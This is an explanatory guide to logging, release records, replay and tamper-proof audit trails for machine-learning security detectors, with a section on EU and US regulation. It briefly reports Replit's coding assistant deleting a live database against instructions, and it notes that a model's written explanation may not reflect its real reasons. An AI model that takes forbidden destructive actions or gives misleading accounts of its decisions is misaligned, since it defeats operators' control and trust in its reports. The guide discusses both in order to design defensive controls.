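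An imperfect alert sorter is more useful when analysts cannot read most of their alerts. At a site with 100,000 alerts a day, a sorter that misses 3% of attacks is much better than a backlog that nobody opens. One attack may also raise several alerts, so wrongly closing one does not always mean missing the attack.

Fixed rules can limit what the model decides. In Canale's design, alerts with a risk score of 0.9 or more go straight to analysts. The model can close the rest only when it outputs a confidence of at least 0.9. It closed none of the 25 attacks that reached it over three simulated periods, but it closed four attacks over three new periods. The detection rate for attack types that the researchers had kept out of tuning was only 17%, so the fixed rules did not make up for weak detection earlier in the pipeline.

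The limits on a tool's actions have to be in ordinary code that checks every action, because a model can ignore instructions in its prompt. Rabanser and colleagues cite Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. The code should hold the list of permitted actions, the hourly limit and the machines that the tool must never touch. The release tests should also include searches that fail or return nothing, and any tool that closes an alert because of them should fail the tests. The team needs to store every prompt and tool call to investigate such failures.

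Rabanser and colleagues recommend requiring a minimum level of consistency before an agent leaves its trial stage, and stricter levels as it gains autonomy. In their view, a tool that fails without warning on one task in ten can still help a person who checks its work, but it should not run unsupervised. A permission applies only to the bundle that passed the tests for it. When the provider replaces the model, the tool should return to the first step and move to each later step only after the new bundle has passed the tests for that step.

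## Records needed to review a decision later

Months after a detector blocks a file, an auditor, an insurer or an analyst handling a complaint may need to find out why. They will need to know what the tool decided, which version decided it, what inputs it used, who could override it, and whether it would decide the same today.

Two sets of records answer them. The release file describes one release bundle, and the decision log describes each item that the tool scored.

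| Question | Decision log | Release file |
|---|---|---|
| What did the tool decide? | Item identifier, time, score, threshold and action | What each action does to the item |
| Which version decided? | Bundle version, and the hash of the copy that was running | Version and hash of every part, and rollout dates |
| On what inputs? | The features, or their hash | The feature code that gives each number its meaning |
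| Who could override it? | Who did, when and why | The roles with permission |
| Would it decide the same today? | Stored inputs to score again | The stored bundle and its fixed test items |

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's bytes. Changing a single byte gives a completely different hash, so two files with the same hash are almost certainly identical. Version numbers are less reliable, because an engineer can change a configuration file and forget to update its number.

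### The release file

This example is for a malware detector on office computers:

| Entry | Bundle 2026.11.2 |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Blocks malicious files on office computers |
| Parts | Version and hash of the model, feature code, preprocessing and configuration; threshold 0.90 |
| Training data | 3.2 million files first seen from January 2025 to June 2026, with sources, number per class, date of the labels and a list of file hashes |
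| Test results | Three false alarms on 775,000 later harmless files; recall 85% |
| Known weaknesses | Recall of 62% on PDFs, which the owner has accepted until 1 March 2027 |
| Approvals | Names and dates for each stage |
| Rollout | Own staff 9 November, canary 10 November, second ring 12 November, everyone 16 November |
| Fallback | Bundle 2026.09.4 |

The list of training hashes takes up only about 100 MB for 3.2 million files. It lets a reviewer check whether a misjudged file was in the training data and, if so, how it was labeled.

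The file should also explain how the team built the challenger, because the size of its training set and the data used to fit its preprocessing affected the outcome in the promotion tests by Fernández-Barrios and colleagues. A two-point win for the challenger means little without a record of the size of both models' training sets and the data used to fit the preprocessing.

In the same study, the researchers put the protocol for each confirmatory stage, including the rules for judging the outcome, under version control before running that stage. A team can do the same with its acceptance criteria. A reviewer can then see that the team set the criteria before it had the results, provided that nobody on the team can rewrite the dates.

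Rejected challengers need release files too, because a reviewer who sees only the winner cannot tell how many attempts came before it. If a team tests 20 challengers that are no better than the incumbent, and each independently has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%.

### The decision log

The log needs an entry for every item, including those the tool let through, because a missed attack raises no alert. Each entry should include both the score and the threshold in use that day, because a reviewer can't tell why an item scoring 0.88 was flagged or let through without knowing the threshold.

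A hash of the inputs proves that a file found later is the one the tool scored. The team can't rescore a lost file from its hash, so it needs to keep the features themselves for some items. This matters most for values the tool fetched from another service, such as an address's reputation, because the service may return a different value later. The log should also distinguish a value of zero from a missing value.

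When an analyst overrides a decision, the system should add a new entry that points to the old one. Editing the original entry would erase what the tool decided.

For a tool built on a large language model, the log also needs the full prompt, the model identifier, the sampling settings, every tool call with its result, and the model's unedited answer. The identifier should include both the name the team requested and the version the provider reports using, in case the name is an alias.

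Storing the tool results lets a short program check a draft report by flagging any address that does not appear in the stored inputs, as one did in the university deployment. The model's written explanation is a weaker record, because the model may give a plausible reason that had little to do with its verdict.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 paper, argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions are insufficient where people and AI work together. It attributes many serious failures to unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody really exercised. Microsoft's experiment with planted wrong verdicts supports this concern. If the log records only "analyst approved", a reviewer can't tell an independent judgement from an approval after a glance at the tool's answer. It helps to record whether the analyst saw the verdict first, which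 evidence they opened, and how long they took. Time per decision can easily become a way of ranking staff, so the team should agree in advance who may see it.

### Reconstructing a wrong quarantine

On 1 December 2026, a payroll clerk complains that the tool removed a payroll program two weeks earlier. The reviewer searches the decision log for the program's hash and finds this:

| Field | Logged value |
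|---|---|
| Item | Hash beginning 7c1e, on computer 0412 |
| Time | 17 November 2026, 09:42:07 UTC |
| Bundle | 2026.11.2, with the hash of the running copy |
| Features | The full list, including "seen on 0 company computers" |
| Score and threshold | 0.93 and 0.90 |
| Action | Quarantine |
| Override | Analyst 14 released the file at 13:10 as a wrong detection |

1. The reviewer compares the bundle's hash with the release file. They match, so the computer was running the approved version. The rollout dates fit as well, because the last ring received the bundle on 16 November.
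2. The reviewer feeds the logged features to the stored bundle and gets 0.93 again. The log is right about what the model returned.
3. The reviewer runs the feature code on the payroll program itself and gets a score of 0.41. Only one feature has changed. The tool now counts the program on 1,900 company computers, but on 17 November it recorded zero.
4. The payroll program had been in use for years, so zero was wrong. The counting service's own log has no replies between 09:30 and 10:05 that morning. The feature code had written a zero when no answer came, which is also what it writes for a program that nobody has seen before.
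5. The release file lists the tests on malformed input. They covered empty, truncated and oversized files, but nobody had tested a lookup that fails.
6. The reviewer searches the log for other files that the tool quarantined in those 35 minutes with a count of zero, and finds 212. With corrected counts, 205 fall below the threshold. Analysts release them and investigate the other seven.

The fault was in the feature code, so retraining the model would not have fixed it. If the log had held only the program's hash, the reviewer would have scored the program again, got 0.41 and perhaps concluded that the problem had been fixed.

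A missing hash can stall a review. In the forum thread *Official route to request Defender detection review* (2026), a developer posting as VectorRoute describes two newly built programs that Microsoft Defender quarantined as a trojan, although it had passed the preceding build using the same version of its detection data. Microsoft's review portal requires a sample of the file, but the samples were in quarantine and nobody had computed their hashes beforehand. VectorRoute did not want to restore the files or weaken the protection to get a sample.

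The one reply suggested collecting the threat identifier, time and file path from Defender's records, rebuilding the program from the same source code on a separate test machine, and submitting the new copy if Defender flagged it. A build system that stores the hash of every file it produces would have let the developer show whether the new copy was identical to a quarantined one.

### Replay

Rescoring an old item with the old bundle and the logged inputs tests whether the log is accurate, while rescoring the same inputs with the current bundle shows whether the tool would decide differently today. A reviewer who runs the current bundle on freshly fetched inputs cannot tell which change altered the result.

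An old bundle runs reliably only with the software libraries it was released with, so the team should store those too. At 2 GB per release and six releases a year, ten years of complete bundles take 120 GB. Different processors may round numbers differently, so a replayed score of 0.9301 instead of 0.9300 matters only if the difference moves the score across the threshold. A team can check its archive once a quarter by replaying 20 old decisions chosen at random.

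Language models are harder to replay because the same prompt can produce different answers. Suppose a tool closed an alert that turned out to be a real attack, and a reviewer reruns the prompt 20 times with the stored tool results. If the model answers "harmless" 14 times, the original verdict was partly luck, and the true rate of "harmless" answers could be anywhere from about 46% to 88%. If the provider has withdrawn the model, nobody can repeat the test, and the stored prompt and answer are the only evidence left. Tool results must come from the log during a replay, because live calls may search today's records or even carry out an action a second time.

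### Volume, sampling and retention

At 1 KB per entry, the running example's 10 million events a day add 10 GB to the log daily, or about 3.65 TB a year. Storing the features as well would add about 37 TB a year, because each event has 2,568 numbers at four bytes each, or about 10 KB.

The cost of keeping the log depends on where it is stored. If plain storage costs $20 per terabyte a month, keeping a full year of 1 KB entries costs $73 a month. If a search system for analysts charges $2 for each gigabyte it receives, the same entries cost $7,300 a year there, and entries with all the features would cost more than $80,000. It makes sense to send alerts to the search system and everything else to plain storage.

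The team can also store less. Much of a 1 KB entry is field names and formatting, and a compact entry with the identifier, hash, time, bundle, score, threshold and action fits into about 100 bytes. A workable plan is:

| Record | Keep for | Storage in use |
|---|---|---|
| Compact entry for every event | 1 year | 0.37 TB |
| Features of every event | 30 days | 3.1 TB |
| Features of all alerts, the 10,000 highest-scoring passed events each day, and a random 1 in 1,000 of the rest | 1 year | 0.08 TB |
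| Prompts, tool results and answers for 199 alerts a day, at 20 KB each | 3 years | Under 0.01 TB |
| Release files and complete bundles | 10 years | 0.12 TB |

Keeping a mix of complete features, compact entries and randomly sampled events takes about as much space as a year of 1 KB entries, and it lets analysts answer more questions. They can use the complete features to rescan events after a faulty release, and the compact entries to check past events against threat intelligence that arrives later. Each randomly kept event stands for 1,000 others, so the log has to record which rule led the system to keep each event. Without that field, an analyst who later uses the sample to estimate missed attacks will get the weights wrong.

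Deleting records on a fixed schedule can destroy evidence. A 30-day limit, for example, can easily expire before anyone has found the fault. When an investigation opens, someone needs to be able to suspend deletion for the affected machines and dates.

Decision logs can expose private information because they contain email addresses, web addresses, user names and, for language-model tools, whole messages. Replacing an IPv4 address with its hash gives little protection, since there are only about 4.3 billion possible addresses and a single graphics card can hash them all within seconds and look for matches. A keyed hash is better because it also depends on a secret key that an outsider does not have. The team stores the key separately from the log and allows only a few named people to use it.

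Logs also attract intruders, who can learn from them which files almost triggered an alert. The system should therefore record each access to the logs, and analysts who need only scores should not see message text.

### Protection against tampering

An intruder who gets control of a machine may try to delete the entries that show how. A hash chain makes such changes visible. The logging program computes a hash for each entry from the entry's content and the hash before it:

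hash of entry *i* = H(hash of entry *i* − 1, content of entry *i*)

In a hash-chained log, altering one entry changes its hash and every hash after it. However, an intruder who controls the whole log can recompute those hashes. The system therefore has to send the newest hash regularly to a separate place, such as an account that the detector's administrators can't access. If it does so every hour on the hour and an intruder takes over at 14:20, nobody can secretly change entries from before 14:00. Entries after 14:00 can still be forged, so a high-value system might send the hash every minute.

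Checking one entry against a chain of 10 million means recomputing a long stretch of the chain. A hash tree avoids this by combining the hashes in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, until one hash remains for the whole day. Proving that one entry belongs to a day of 10 million takes 24 further hashes, less than 1 KB. The team can give a customer that proof without showing the rest of the log.

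Deleting personal data would break the hash chain, so the system encrypts the personal fields with a separate key for each person and computes the chain over the encrypted text. To erase someone's data, the team destroys their key. The entries remain and the hashes still match, but nobody can read that person's fields.

A chain can't show that an entry was true when the program wrote it. A compromised detector can log a harmless score for a malicious file, and the chain will preserve that false entry. The independent counts and fixed test items used to find broken data feeds also help here, because they don't depend on the detector's own records.

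### Formats in use

Shared formats let a reviewer use ordinary tools instead of a team's private scripts.

A digital signature shows who released a file and that nobody has altered it since. The Open Source Security Foundation's model-signing tool, which reached version 1.0 in April 2025, hashes every file in a model and signs the list of hashes. Nvidia uses this format for models in its catalogue. A signature on the model alone doesn't cover the threshold or configuration, so a team should sign the list of hashes in its release file.

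A software bill of materials lists a program's components. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, both have fields for models and datasets, so they suit the "parts" and "training data" entries of the release file. They have few fields for approvals or rollout dates.

The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework, which AWS, Splunk and other companies started in 2022, gives security products common names for the fields in their events. OpenTelemetry, a widely used standard for monitoring software, has conventions for recording calls to language models, with separate fields for the model requested and the model that produced the response. A team will probably have to add its own fields for the bundle hash and the threshold.

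### What the law requires

The logging duties in the EU's AI Act probably do not cover most security tools, because they apply only to "high-risk" systems. These are systems for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as running critical infrastructure, and safety components of products that fall under the laws in Annex I. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems.

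An AI system used in critical infrastructure counts as high-risk only if it is a safety component, and the Act's recitals exclude components intended solely for cybersecurity. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's summary of the European Commission's draft guidelines, places cybersecurity monitoring of energy grid networks outside the high-risk category. The category does include detecting anomalies in a working grid's data to monitor load distribution or shutdown procedures, if the operator is a designated critical entity. One anomaly detector could do both jobs, so the "purpose" entry in the release file can affect its legal classification.

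The exclusion covers only safety components. Annex III separately covers systems that monitor employees' behaviour at work, so a tool that scores staff to find insider threats may be high-risk, and its owner should get legal advice.

For systems that do fall under the Act, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and substantial modifications and monitor the systems in use. It sets minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd: the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. The engineering guide aai-institute's *Record-Keeping* explains how to meet the general duty with familiar tools: a log of the model's decisions, versioned datasets,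 and a run identifier from which engineers can reconstruct how they made a model.

Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep the logs for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period (artificialintelligenceact.eu). Organisations that use these systems must do the same for logs under their control. Six months is too short for a security tool, because some missed attacks are discovered later than that. The Act's technical documentation, which is similar to a release file, must be kept available for ten years. In a guide to Article 12, Flux Point Studios (2026) points out that a system often outlives the contract with the vendor that hosts it, so relying on the vendor's logs alone is risky. A buyer can ask for regular log exports in the contract.

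Under the 2026 regulation, a high-risk system on the market before the new dates does not have to comply until its design changes significantly, although public authorities have a final deadline of 2 August 2030. Monthly retraining may count as a significant change, and a complete series of release files is the best evidence of whether it does. The regulation also dropped the planned compulsory monitoring template and instead requires the Commission to publish guidance with a voluntary one by 2 September 2027.

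European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines for technical standards in April and August 2025. They published the first harmonised standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the rest are still in development, so a team that builds its log now should keep the fields easy to extend.

The EU's **Cyber Resilience Act** matters more to security vendors because it covers products with digital elements and lists antivirus software and intrusion detection systems as important products. Its reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, and the main duties follow on 11 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*. Manufacturers must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning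 that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product or that a severe incident has affected its security. A vendor can meet that deadline only if it can quickly look up which releases contain the faulty part and which customers have them.

From December 2027, manufacturers must also have a software bill of materials and keep technical documentation for at least ten years. The Commission's July 2026 guidance explains what counts as a "substantial modification". Vendors should record in each release file why they think the release does or does not qualify.

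The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since 17 January 2025, and it has no exception for security tools. Firms must record, test, assess and approve changes to their IT systems, and a release file can document these steps. The detailed rules under DORA also require firms to decide which events to log and for how long, to protect logs against tampering and deletion, and to synchronise their clocks. In the payroll example, a clock that was an hour wrong would have hidden the link between the quarantine and the failed lookup.

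**United States.** Guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is voluntary for private companies, but federal agencies have to follow SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls. In August 2025, NIST added a control to the catalogue for a standard, machine-readable log format, and another for finding the root cause when a software update fails. In December 2025, it published a preliminary draft profile on cybersecurity and AI, part of which covers using AI for defence. Neither document specifies which fields a detector's decision log should contain, so an American team outside regulated industries has to choose its own.
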